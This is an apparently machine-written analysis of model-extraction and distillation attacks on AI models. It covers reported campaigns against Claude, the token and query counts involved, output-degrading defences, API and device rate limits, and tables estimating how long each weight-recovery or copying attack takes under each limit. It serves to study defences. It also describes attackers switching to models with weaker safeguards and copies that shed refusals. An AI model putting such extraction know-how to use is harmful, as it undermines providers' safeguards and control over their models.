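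The totals also include exchanges that never became training examples. Zhipu made more than 3 million exchanges in ten days of June, and Anthropic says most of them went to cleaning up material Zhipu had already collected. Other exchanges were used to grade another model's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and saved at least some of the replies. An OpenAI letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, describes a similar shift toward pipelines in which collecting answers is only one of several stages.

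The choice of questions fits what Shafran and colleagues found for classifiers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent Claude real conversations between their own models and their users. A company with many users already has the right kind of input in the requests its own model has to handle, so it doesn't have to invent prompts and can spend its whole budget on answers it can use.

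### Exchanges and tokens

An exchange with a language model is a poor unit for comparison because a one-word reply and a long program both count as one exchange. A label from a ten-class classifier carries at most 3.3 bits. Each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry up to 15 bits, so a 2,000-token answer can carry up to 30,000. Real text is predictable and carries much less, but one long answer still provides far more information for training a copy than one label does.

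Each token in the answer also works as a training example. The copy predicts the next token from the text so far, and training adjusts its weights according to the token the target produced. The attacker has label-only access, but a single query supplies thousands of labels. These labels are not independent, because most tokens in a sentence follow from the rest, so training on 2,000 tokens from one answer usually improves the copy less than training on 2,000 tokens from many different answers.

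The security agencies mention "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which is too vague to give an average length, so the table shows what the reported counts would amount to at two assumed lengths. These are 500 tokens for a fairly short answer and 5,000 for one with long reasoning or a lot of code.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens at 500 each | Tokens at 5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
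| Unnamed sender, Gemini | 100,000 | 50 million | 500 million |
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 75 million | 750 million |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 1.7 billion | 17 billion |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 6.5 billion | 65 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 76 billion | 755 billion |

Answer length alone changes the estimate tenfold. At 5,000 tokens an answer, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would have produced more text than MiniMax's 13 million at 500. The number of exchanges is even less informative for agents, because a coding agent may send a new request after every command it runs and take dozens of exchanges to finish one task. An attacker collecting examples of complete tasks would then get far fewer examples than exchanges.

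Token counts don't measure quality either. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, increasing the training text from 25 million to 150 million tokens brought essentially no improvement to a model with 13 billion parameters. At 500 tokens an answer, that is an increase from 50,000 to 300,000 exchanges, a range that includes the Gemini campaign and DeepSeek's February total. Extra text can therefore add almost nothing if it is of the wrong kind or the copy is too small to use it. The result predates the campaigns of 2026, which sought worked reasoning and agent tasks, so it doesn't show that those exchanges were wasted.

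### How much did the exchanges contribute?

The security agencies call distillation the core of the six Chinese companies' AI strategy. They say it shortened development and cut costs. They also say the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted for training is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the data.

Anthropic is more cautious about the size of the effect. Klein told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. In September, Anthropic added that its own research had found significant improvement from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It didn't give the number of exchanges or the size of the improvement. The claim is plausible, and Klein mentions in NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* that the company gets better results from distilling its own models.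 But a published experiment would be stronger evidence, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and in February cited the campaigns as a reason for restricting exports of advanced chips.

Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, doubts that every reported use of distillation mattered. Anthropic had described DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good outputs. Lambert considers the number of samples very small and thinks DeepSeek probably used them to start off an internal model or run a minor experiment. He does consider distillation a key step in the stage where a model learns to reason by imitating written examples. His objection about sample size applies less to the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to DeepSeek, although that total doesn't show how many were used for training.

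In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee who replied that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, which left 15 days to train a new frontier model. Fifteen days is far too short to train such a model from scratch, but it might be enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in a last round of training. The reply therefore weakens the claim that K3 depended on Fable 5 but doesn't rule out some use of it.

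The security agencies repeated the accusation in September and said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data. Anthropic's report from that month gives the accusation little support. Only one of the distillation cases in the report involved Fable, and that was an attempt by Zhipu. According to Anthropic, Moonshot mostly targeted the Opus models.

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it reported the February accusations. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that China's commerce ministry called the US government's accusations groundless and a case of double standards. Commentators made a similar charge after the February disclosure,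 according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. They pointed to accusations about how Anthropic collects its own data, such as a case over scraping content from Reddit. This criticism is relevant to whether the campaigns were fair, but not to how much they achieved.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies more than large ones with plenty of their own data. If so, the exchanges mainly saved time. To measure how much, a developer would have to train the same model with and without them, and none of these accounts includes such a comparison.

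### Making each answer less useful

A provider can also leave the number of queries alone and try to make each one teach less. Cheng and colleagues propose replacing the target f_t with a defence model d that maximises

U(f_t, d; P) − λ × U(f_s, f_t; Q).

U is the agreement between two models on a scale from 0 to 1, P is the distribution of ordinary customers' inputs, and f_s is the copy an attacker would train on d's answers. The number λ sets how much agreement with the original model the provider will give up to make the copy worse.

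In training, they simulate the attacker by altering the training images and fitting a copy to d's answers on them. They then adjust d so that it stays close to the target on normal images but the copy ends up further from the target, and repeat both steps. The service averages the answers of several such models with different architectures.

When the attacker's inputs look like the customers', this defence can make d harder to learn from a given number of queries, but it can't keep the copy worse than the service itself. A copy that matched d perfectly would agree with the target as often as d does, and d must agree often for customers to get good answers. Shafran and colleagues similarly conclude that, whatever the defence, a provider can do little against an attacker with unlimited queries unless it makes its own model worse.

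Language model providers do something comparable. Claude summarises its reasoning before it responds, which according to Anthropic makes the transcripts less useful for training. Google says some of its defences can reduce the performance of a model trained on Gemini's answers, and the US agencies advise companies to alter responses subtly when they suspect distillation. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable after its safeguards degraded the results, and then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

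### What weights would give that a copy does not

An attacker who has trained a copy can run it offline, modify it and sell access to it without paying the original provider, just as they could with stolen weights. A copy can even be more convenient than stolen weights, since the attacker chooses its architecture and can make it small enough to run cheaply.

However, stolen weights would work immediately, while a copy needs further training and usually a capable model to start from. Developers pretrain large language models on trillions of tokens, so even the higher estimate for Alibaba, 755 billion tokens, is small by comparison. The exchanges mostly refine a model that is already pretrained.

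Recovered weights also reproduce the original's behavior on inputs the attacker never sent, including its rare mistakes. That would help an attacker search offline for inputs that fool the original, because any input that fools the exact weights also fools the service, unless the provider has added other checks. An input that fools a trained copy may not fool the original. A competitor who only wants a good coding model has little use for an exact match and may be better off without the mistakes.

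Weights would include any refusals the developer had trained into the model, though the attacker could try to train them out. A copy, however, learns refusals only if the attacker keeps examples of them, and Anthropic considers models made by illicit distillation unlikely to retain its safeguards. In its September report, Anthropic adds that such a model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic published no measurements for this claim either.

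Distillation and weight extraction both copy a model as it is at one moment, while its developer keeps improving it. A distiller can switch its remaining queries to the newer model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax could still use the answers it had already collected, but an attacker partway through recovering the old model's weights would have had to start again on the new one.

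## What query rates do legitimate device and API users need?

A provider can limit attackers' queries only as far as legitimate users can tolerate the same limit, whether the attackers want the weights or a trained copy. Legitimate query rates vary enormously. A phone may run its face-matching model a hundred times a day and a camera effect 30 times a second, while a company whose chatbot runs on a commercial API may send millions of requests a day from one account.

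### What a device can run and what its features need

Benchmarks measure how fast a device can run a model. The industry group MLCommons publishes MLPerf Mobile for phones and laptops, and MLPerf Tiny for the small chips in sensors and household gadgets. Both time tasks such as classifying a picture or recognising a spoken keyword. In a single-stream test, the next input arrives as soon as the device finishes the last one, so the result is the device's top speed. A classifier that takes 5 milliseconds per picture could process 200 a second, or about 17 million a day. Users take far fewer photos than that, so a rate limit based on top speed would be far looser than a photo-classifying feature requires.

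The table gives rough estimates of the query rates one user's features need. The daily figures depend on the assumptions in the last column and are not measurements.

| Feature | One inference covers | Rate while running | If it ran all day | Ordinary day | Assumed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live camera effect | one video frame | 30 a second | 2,592,000 | 36,000 | 20 minutes of filming |
| Wake-word detection | one slice of audio | 10 a second | 864,000 | 864,000 | always listening |
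| Home security camera | one video frame | 1 a second | 86,400 | 86,400 | always watching |
| Keyboard prediction | one keystroke | 4 a second | 345,600 | 9,000 | 1,500 words typed |
| On-device language model | one token | 20 a second | 1,728,000 | 6,000 | 20 answers of 300 tokens |
| Face unlock | one attempt | 1 every 2 seconds | 43,200 | 100 | 100 unlocks |
| Photo classification | one photo | 1 a second | 86,400 | 20 | 20 new photos |

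Only the two always-on features need their full rate all day. The camera effect needs 30 frames a second whenever someone opens the camera, but a cap of 30 a second by itself allows 72 times as many inferences a day as the ordinary use in the table. A provider who wants a tighter limit has to add a daily cap, and should base it on heavy users. Someone who broadcasts live for eight hours needs 864,000 inferences, so a cap near the average would switch the effect off mid-broadcast. Designers can reduce the demand somewhat, for example by running the model on every third frame and using simpler motion tracking in between.

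Wake-word detection needs many inferences on overlapping slices of audio. If each slice lasts one second and starts a tenth of a second after the last, neighbouring slices share 90% of their sound. At that rate, an attacker who plays recordings into the microphone gets 864,000 answers a day, but they cover only 86,400 non-overlapping one-second clips.

Photo classification needs many queries on the first day and few on most later days. A new phone may have to sort a library of 20,000 pictures, which would take 200 days at a limit of 100 queries a day. A token bucket that starts with 20,000 tokens and refills at 100 a day would solve this, but it would also let an attacker make 20,000 queries immediately.

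For a language model, the effect of a rate limit depends heavily on what it counts. Someone who reads 250 words a minute reads about six tokens a second, so a phone that generates 20 tokens a second outpaces that reader. But each layer also processes every token of the prompt, so a cap of 100 prompts a day would allow 400,000 inputs a day to a shielded layer if every prompt contained a 4,000-token document.

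Running a model in secure hardware can make it too slow for some features, even without a rate limit. At the speed Hanzlik and colleagues measured inside SGX, VGG-16 could sort 20 new photos in 23 seconds but is far too slow for a live camera effect. A model this slow suits only features that people use rarely, and those features can also tolerate a low rate limit.

A lifetime quota has to cover years of use. Over three years, the ordinary use in the table adds up to about 39 million inferences for the camera effect, 10 million for the keyboard and 110,000 for face unlock. A provider would have to set the quota well above these figures or be ready to increase it, because customers would reasonably consider a phone faulty if its keyboard stopped predicting words after two years.

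### Why a few failed attempts are enough for face unlock

Phones already strictly limit unlock attempts. Apple's Face ID has required the passcode after five failed matches since its launch in 2017. Wrong passcode guesses trigger increasing delays, and the owner can set the phone to erase its data after ten of them. Without these limits, a thief making ten guesses a second could try all million possible six-digit passcodes in about 28 hours. With only ten guesses, the chance of success is 1 in 100,000 if the owner picked the digits at random.

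This limit works because the owner unlocks the phone perhaps only a hundred times a day and nearly always succeeds, while a stranger nearly always fails. The phone can therefore count only failed attempts, and an owner may use face unlock for years and seldom notice the limit.

Most models have neither property. A camera effect runs tens of thousands of times in 20 minutes, and none of those runs counts as a failure. When a classifier labels a picture "dog", the label doesn't show whether the sender wanted to sort a photo or find a decision boundary. Every extraction query gets a valid answer, so there are no wrong guesses to count.

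Even for face unlock, the limit protects the phone from strangers but does little to protect the matching model from the phone's owner, who can enter the passcode after every fifth failure and start again. If each round of five failures and a passcode entry takes 20 seconds, the owner can make 21,600 failed attempts a day.

Some services come closer to the face-unlock case. A hospital's scan classifier might run only 50 times a day, so its provider could set a low cap. A service could also treat impossible inputs as failures. The attack by Liu and colleagues, for example, uses pixel values far outside the range of any real image. This check would catch a careless attacker, but not one who sent only valid images.

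### What language-model APIs allow

API providers publish much higher limits than any single person needs. The table gives the standard limits for one leading model from each of three providers. The OpenAI and Google figures date from October 2026 and the Anthropic figures from November 2026. The last column shows how many requests a customer could make in a day at the full request rate.

| Model and tier | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Requests a day |
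|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | 7.2 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | 14.4 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | 21.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Start | 4,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out | 5.8 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Build | 10,000 | 5 million in, 1 million out | 14.4 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Scale | 13,000 | 10 million in, 2 million out | 18.7 million |
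| Gemini 4 Argon, Tier 1 | no limit by tier | 500,000 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Tier 2 | no limit by tier | 1 million | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Tier 3 | no limit by tier | 2 million | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Tier 4 | no limit by tier | 10 million | – |

The first three rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI automatically moves an organization up a tier as it buys more credit, and *OpenAI API Rate Limits* (Cable, 2026) lists the thresholds as $5, $100 and $500 in total purchases. Anthropic assigns tiers by usage history and account standing, and may start new customers in an Evaluation tier with lower limits. Google Cloud bases tiers on a customer's spending over the past 30 days, from $10 for Tier 1 to more than $50,000 for Tier 4.

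Few customers can use the full request rate, because they reach a token limit first. On the Scale tier, the output limit allows Opus 5.5 an average of only 154 tokens per request at the full rate. A customer who wants 500-token answers can get 4,000 a minute, or 5.8 million a day. GPT-6 Astra's Grow tier allows about 2,670 tokens per request at the full rate, so customers with short questions and answers reach the request limit first.

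Token limits can also allow more input than the stated number. Anthropic, for example, does not count input that it has recently processed and stored in a cache. In its example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute and an 80% cache hit rate can send a total of 10 million a minute. An attacker whose prompts all begin with the same long instructions would also benefit.

Google Cloud's figures set how much of a customer's traffic gets priority, and Google serves anything above that when it has spare capacity. Google Cloud also had a limit of 30,000 requests a minute per model and region in June 2026, but its October documentation no longer mentions it. For its separate Gemini API for developers, Google shows customers their request limits in an account dashboard. As of October 2026, it may also stop a paid project that spends more than $10, $50 or $200 in ten minutes, depending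 on the project's tier.

For expensive models, the monthly bill usually restricts sustained use more than the rate limit does. Cable gives OpenAI's monthly usage limit for the Grow tier as $200,000 in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million uncached input tokens in October, so a customer using the full published rate of 40 million tokens a minute would spend at least $400 a minute and reach the monthly limit in a little over eight hours. To make $200,000 last a 30-day month, the customer would have to average about 460,000 input tokens a minute, roughly 1% of the published rate. Anthropic's monthly spend caps were $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three tiers in November.

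With a cheap model, a customer can reach the rate limit first. In August 2026, OpenAI listed a top rate of 30,000 requests a minute for *GPT-5.6 Luna*, at 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. A customer who sent 100 tokens and received 10 per request could make 1.3 billion requests in a month for about $41,500.

Providers have raised these limits as demand has grown. In September 2025, OpenAI raised GPT-5's limit on its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). Willison listed Anthropic's top standard tier at 2 million input tokens a minute, which Opus 5.5 customers now get on the Start tier. In June 2026, Google Cloud's highest published tier for its Gemini Pro models allowed 2 million tokens a minute, and by October it had added a tier that allowed 10 million.

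### Batches and negotiated capacity

One request can contain several queries. OpenAI advises customers who reach the request limit with tokens to spare to put several tasks into each request. An attacker who asks a language model to label 20 short texts in one request gets 20 labels, although the labels may be less independent than if each text had been sent separately.

Batch services go much further. They accept large collections of requests, process them in the background and usually charge less. Anthropic lets a customer put up to 100,000 requests in one batch and, on the Scale tier in November 2026, keep 500,000 waiting at a time. The limit on calls to the batch service (4,000 a minute on that tier) therefore hardly restricts the number of queries. The queue restricts them instead, and the most a customer can get through is

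queries a day = queue size × 24 / hours each query waits.

A queue of 500,000 that clears once a day allows 500,000 queries a day, while one that clears every hour allows 12 million. These queries are in addition to those allowed under the ordinary limits.

OpenAI limits its batch queue by tokens, which count towards the limit until their job is complete. In October 2026, the limits for GPT-6 Astra were 3 million, 200 million and 15 billion tokens on the three tiers. Batch processing costs half the standard price, but a Grow customer who filled the queue once a day would still spend at least $75,000 a day on uncached input and reach the $200,000 monthly limit within three days.

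Large customers can negotiate higher limits. Anthropic's Custom tier has no monthly spend cap, and customers arrange their limits with an account team. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers enterprise customers capacity beyond their rate limits. For older models, OpenAI sells capacity in blocks. Its undated price for a GPT-5.5 block, which adds 50,000 input tokens a minute, is $750 a day with a 30-day minimum, so each block costs at least $22,500.

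OpenAI also restricts how fast traffic may grow. Once a customer reaches a million input tokens a minute, it advises them to increase that rate by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A customer following this advice could go from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute in about two and a half hours.

### What image-classification services allow

Image classifiers are closer than language models to the networks in most extraction papers, although commercial classifiers are far larger than those networks. Their published limits are lower than those for language models and use units that are easier to compare with a query count.

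| Service | Default limit | Images a day at that rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision, label detection | 1,800 a minute | 2.6 million | August 2026 |
| Amazon Rekognition, first group of image operations | 5 or 50 a second, by region | 432,000 or 4.3 million | November 2026 |
| Amazon Rekognition, second group | 25 or 100 a second, by region | 2.2 million or 8.6 million | November 2026 |
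| Azure Vision, free tier | 20 a minute | 28,800 | undated |
| Azure Vision, paid tier | up to 20 a second | 1.7 million | undated |

Google Cloud lets a customer send 16 images in one request, but its label-detection quota counts each image, so batching does not raise the limit. The quota is 1,800 images a minute, or 30 a second, which is the same rate as the camera effect. Each of a customer's projects has its own quota.

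The limits in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* apply separately to each operation in each region. In Northern Virginia, each operation has a limit of 50 or 100 requests a second. A customer can triple that by also using Oregon and Ireland, without opening a second account.

All three companies consider requests for higher limits. Microsoft asks customers who want 50 or more transactions a second on Azure Vision to file a support ticket with a brief business justification. Another Microsoft page gives the default for Azure AI services as 10 a second, so the paid-tier figure in the table may not apply to every customer. Google reviews each request above its maximum and may ask for more information. An attacker would need a believable reason for sending so many images, but online shops, photo libraries and moderation companies have legitimate ones.

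### Why the largest customer sets the limit

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a million users who each send ten requests a day. Its account makes 10 million requests a day, which averages about 6,900 a minute and perhaps twice that at busy times. This is within the Grow tier's limit for GPT-6 Astra, but a limit low enough to hinder an attacker sending 1,000 requests a minute would make the company's product unusable. If every account has the same limit, it must be higher than the largest customer's peak, so an attacker with any account could also send requests at that rate.

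The reported distillation campaigns were small by this standard. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged 1.6 million a day, less than a tenth of what one Scale organization may request from Opus 5.5. At 500 tokens an answer, they would also have used less than a third of its output allowance. The rate limit alone would not have stopped a single account from collecting that much, though the operators would also have faced spend caps and identity checks.

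Tiers help because they let a provider set lower rate limits for unknown customers, but how much they help depends on what it takes to move up. If Cable's thresholds are right, a new OpenAI customer can get the highest standard rate by buying $500 of credit, which can then be spent on queries. Google's top tier requires more than $50,000 of spending in 30 days, which would deter a student but probably not a rival company. Even customers on a lower tier may get extra capacity when demand is low.

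A provider can also ask its large customers to limit their own users. OpenAI recommends that these customers set daily, weekly or monthly caps per user and consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds them. The chatbot company could allow each user 100 requests a day, ten times the average, and almost nobody would object. But only the company can count each user's requests separately, and the cap doesn't protect OpenAI if the company is the attacker.

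Devices should be easier to limit than API accounts, because each one normally serves one person or household, but a cap still has to allow for the heaviest users. If a feature has a million users, a daily cap that affects one in a thousand of them cuts off a thousand people a day. Reducing that to ten people may require a cap many times higher than the typical user needs, and an attacker who owns the same device can use all of it.

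### Four reference rates

The four rates below cover features ranging from live video to ones people use only occasionally. The last column gives the total number of queries over three years, which is the smallest lifetime quota that would let a device sustain that rate for that long.

| Reference rate | A legitimate use that fits it | Queries a day | Queries in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 a second | a live camera effect that processes every frame | 2,592,000 | 2.8 billion |
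| One a second | a home security camera that looks for people | 86,400 | 95 million |
| 10,000 a day | keyboard prediction for someone who types about 1,600 words | 10,000 | 11 million |
| 100 a day | face unlock, or sorting a day's new photos | 100 | 110,000 |

Each rate is about 9 to 100 times lower than the one above it. The first rate is also Google Cloud Vision's default for one project, so it can represent a modest API customer as well as a device. Large language-model customers are well above that rate. OpenAI's Grow tier allows 15,000 requests a minute, or 250 a second.

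The two daily rates need a separate limit on bursts. A keyboard limited to 10,000 predictions a day must still respond to every keystroke, and an attacker sending 30 queries a second could use the whole day's allowance in under six minutes.

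## How long would each attack take under one user's limit?

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues recovered the 100,480 weights of the 784-128-1 network from its scores with 2^21.5 queries, or about 2.97 million. For one account or device, the four reference rates turn that count into these times:

- at 30 a second, 2.97 million / 30 = 98,900 seconds, or about 27 hours
- at one a second, 2.97 million / 86,400 = 34 days
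- at 10,000 a day, 2.97 million / 10,000 = 297 days
- at 100 a day, 2.97 million / 100 = 29,700 days, or 81 years

With no rate limit, the attack took less than an hour, so it averaged more than 800 queries a second. Even the loosest of the four rates would have slowed it at least 27-fold.

The table repeats the calculation for the other attacks.

| Attack | Queries | 30 a second | One a second | 10,000 a day | 100 a day |
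|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exposed layer with 768 inputs | 769 | 26 seconds | 13 minutes | first day | 8 days |
| Classifier copy, attacker has 3,000 suitable images | 3,000 | 100 seconds | 50 minutes | first day | 30 days |
| One LLaMA-3 8B layer behind reused masks | 14,346 | 8 minutes | 4 hours | second day | 143 days |
| 784-128-1 network, scores | 2^21.5 (2.97 million) | 27 hours | 34 days | 297 days | 81 years |
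| Distillation campaign against a language model | 16 million | 6 days | 185 days | 4.4 years | 438 years |
| Classifier copy, attacker has no images | 20 million | 8 days | 231 days | 5.5 years | 548 years |
| Digit network, eight hidden layers of 8, scores | 2^28.1 (288 million) | 111 days | 9.1 years | 79 years | 7,900 years |
| CIFAR-10 network, eight hidden layers of 8, scores | 2^29.8 (935 million) | 361 days | 30 years | 256 years | 25,600 years |
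| LeNet-5's two convolutional layers, labels | 2^30.96 (2.1 billion) | 2.2 years | 66 years | 572 years | 57,200 years |
| Digit network, four hidden layers of 16, labels | 2^32.31 (5.3 billion) | 5.6 years | 169 years | 1,460 years | 146,000 years |
| Digit network, six hidden layers of 16, labels | 2^36.62 (106 billion) | 112 years | 3,350 years | 28,900 years | 2.9 million years |

A daily cap usually lets the attacker use the whole allowance at once, so an attack that needs fewer than 10,000 queries can finish on the first day.

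Attacks that use more queries don't necessarily produce a better copy. The copies of the two eight-layer networks were wrong on about a quarter of inputs, and the LeNet-5 attack leaves out the fully connected layers. Chen and colleagues report that the LeNet-5 attack ran in 12.65 hours, but at 30 queries a second, the queries alone would take more than two years.

The times also depend on what the limit counts. In their attack on the output layers of commercial language models, Carlini and colleagues distinguish the number of queries, which determines how long the attack takes under a request limit, from the number of tokens, which determines the bill. They trade one for the other by biasing the model to repeat a single token m times and reading four logits at each repetition. This takes 1/(4m) queries and (1 + m)/(4m) tokens per logit.

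Setting m = 10 cuts the queries for ada's output layer from 13 million to 1.3 million, and the time at one request a second from 149 days to 15. The number of tokens falls by less than half, so a token cap would have preserved more of the delay than a cap on requests alone.

### How long is a model worth stealing?

The largest attack that one account or device can finish is the rate multiplied by the model's useful life:

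| Rate | 30 days | Seven weeks | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 a second | 78 million | 127 million | 946 million | 2.8 billion |
| One a second | 2.6 million | 4.2 million | 32 million | 95 million |
| 10,000 a day | 300,000 | 490,000 | 3.7 million | 11 million |
| 100 a day | 3,000 | 4,900 | 36,500 | 110,000 |

For a model inside a device, the device's service life is a reasonable first estimate of how long an attacker has. If a phone lasts three years and allows 30 queries a second, its owner has time to recover LeNet-5's convolutional layers from labels, but not the four-layer digit network. A car or a factory camera might stay in service for ten years, which is long enough for the four-layer network too. These figures assume that the attacker keeps the device plugged in and queries it day and night. The attacker may have longer if the manufacturer puts the same model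 in its next product.

Model updates can limit the time available for an attack. An attacker solving for the weights needs every answer to come from the same network, so answers collected before and after an update can't be combined. At one query a second, the 784-128-1 attack takes 34 days, so a provider who replaced all the weights every 30 days would interrupt it before it finished.

How much a model update sets the attacker back depends on the attack. If the model returns scores, the attacker recovers one layer at a time, so an update that changes only the last layers leaves the earlier results valid. The attacker can check this with few queries by predicting a few critical points from the recovered weights and querying the model there. If the model returns only labels, Ito and colleagues collect nearly all their data before they recover the first layer. An update during that phase leaves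 the attacker with folds from a network they can no longer query, so they can't search for missing weights or check doubtful neurons.

A small update to the weights may give little protection against an attacker who has already extracted them. The old weights would be a good first guess at the new ones, and Carlini and colleagues' refinement step might then correct the differences. Whether this would save many queries after a typical update is untested in the attacks described so far. Reordering the neurons or rescaling their weights would give no protection, because the attacker recovers the weights only up to such changes.

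The provider also has to stop the old model from running. A device's owner can refuse an update or keep the device offline. Secure hardware could block a model after an expiry date, but then a phone that stayed offline too long would lose the feature. An API provider can withdraw the old version, though customers who built products on it will want notice.

An update doesn't reset distillation in the same way. When MiniMax switched to a newer Claude model during the campaign Anthropic reported, it could still use the answers it had already collected.

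Competitors overtake the most capable language models faster than people replace their devices. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index and tracks which model scores highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so the meaningful leads were probably somewhat longer.

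At one exchange a second, a campaign of 16 million exchanges would take 185 days, nearly four times the median lead. That delay is a real obstacle for a rival who wants to match the current leader, but an overtaken model can still be worth stealing until an equally good one is free to download. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150.0 and led for 61 days. Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone can download, scored 151.4 when it came out in April 2026. By that measure, GPT-5's weights were worth stealing for up to about eight months, although the uncertainty in both scores is larger than the gap between them.

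### What the queries cost

When the model runs on a device, the attacker pays only for the device and some electricity. An API provider charges for every call or token, and the total can be more than an attacker can afford, even one with plenty of time.

The table uses two prices. *Can't Steal?* (2022) estimates the cost of copying image models at $1 per 1,000 queries, based on Amazon's prices at the time. The other price is OpenAI's August 2026 rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, at which a request with 100 input tokens and 10 output tokens cost $0.000032, or about 3 cents per 1,000 requests. Nobody has recovered a language model's full weights this way, so the last column shows only what the same number of cheap queries would cost today.

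| Attack | Queries | At $1 per 1,000 | At Luna's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier copy with 3,000 images | 3,000 | $3 | 10 cents |
| 784-128-1 network, scores | 2.97 million | $3,000 | $95 |
| Classifier copy without images | 20 million | $20,000 | $640 |
| CIFAR-10 network, eight layers, scores | 935 million | $935,000 | $30,000 |
| Digit network, four layers, labels | 5.3 billion | $5.3 million | $170,000 |
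| Digit network, six layers, labels | 106 billion | $106 million | $3.4 million |

Prices can fall a long way. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2019), a million 100-character translation queries cost $2,000 in total. If 100 characters make about 25 tokens and each translation is as long as the original, Luna would translate the same million queries for about $35, plus the cost of any instructions. A provider can keep its rate limit unchanged for years, but competition may force its prices down.

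The listed price per token can also be a misleading guide to an attack's cost. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) prices a different attack, which infers information from a model's hidden context, at list prices from August 4, 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a mid-range price but was by far the most expensive model to attack, because it produced about eight times as many reasoning tokens as visible ones and customers pay for both. Running the same attack's full set of queries on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost $7.26.

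Whether any of these sums is worth paying depends on what it would cost to train the model instead. For the small networks in the label-only experiments, stealing makes no financial sense. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each example, while answering a query takes about two, so

computation for the queries / computation for training = Q / (3 × examples × passes through the data).

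Ito and colleagues trained their digit networks with 30 passes through 60,000 images, which took about as much computation as answering 5.4 million queries. Answering 5.3 billion queries therefore takes about 1,000 times as much computation as training the four-layer network did. For the six-layer network, the ratio is about 20,000. Even if the provider charged only for computing power, an attacker who had the training images would save money by training a new network.

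An attack that needs fewer queries can cost less than training the model. *Can't Steal?* reports copying an image encoder, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Training the original took 20 hours on one graphics chip and cost $58.68. The attack took 37 minutes of chip time and cost $11.83, including about $10 for roughly 10,000 queries. The copy performed similarly to the original on the tasks people use such encoders for. One account limited to one query per second could have made the 10,000 queries in under three hours.

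*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) applies the idea to commercial models that turn text into numbers for search. The model outputs used for training cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and the whole project cost under $300. Cohere had also published its model's outputs for some large public text collections. An attacker could download those outputs without making any queries, so no rate limit would apply.

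For a large language model, the gap between copying and training is much wider. At 500 to 5,000 tokens per answer, 16 million exchanges yield 8 to 80 billion tokens. If the developer trained the original model on ten trillion tokens, then by the formula above (with tokens in place of queries and examples), generating those answers takes at most 0.3% as much computation as training did. At an illustrative $25 per million output tokens, the answers would cost between $200,000 and $2 million.

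Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, a figure it labels speculative. If a dollar buys 5 × 10^17 operations, the training cost about $130 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. A distiller still has to pay for a base model and further training, but the price of the answers is unlikely to deter a well-funded competitor.

### Which attacks a limit stops

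Suppose an attacker with one device barely notices a limit if the attack takes less than a week, and gives up if it takes more than three years. The attacks then sort as follows:

| Limit | Barely slowed | Delayed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 a second | exposed layer; masked layer; classifier copy with images; 784-128-1 from scores; 16-million-exchange campaign | classifier copy without images; both eight-layer networks from scores; LeNet-5 layers from labels | four- and six-layer networks from labels |
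| One a second | exposed layer; masked layer; classifier copy with images | 784-128-1 from scores; 16-million-exchange campaign; classifier copy without images | both eight-layer networks from scores; all three label-only attacks |
| 10,000 a day | exposed layer; masked layer; classifier copy with images | 784-128-1 from scores | everything else |
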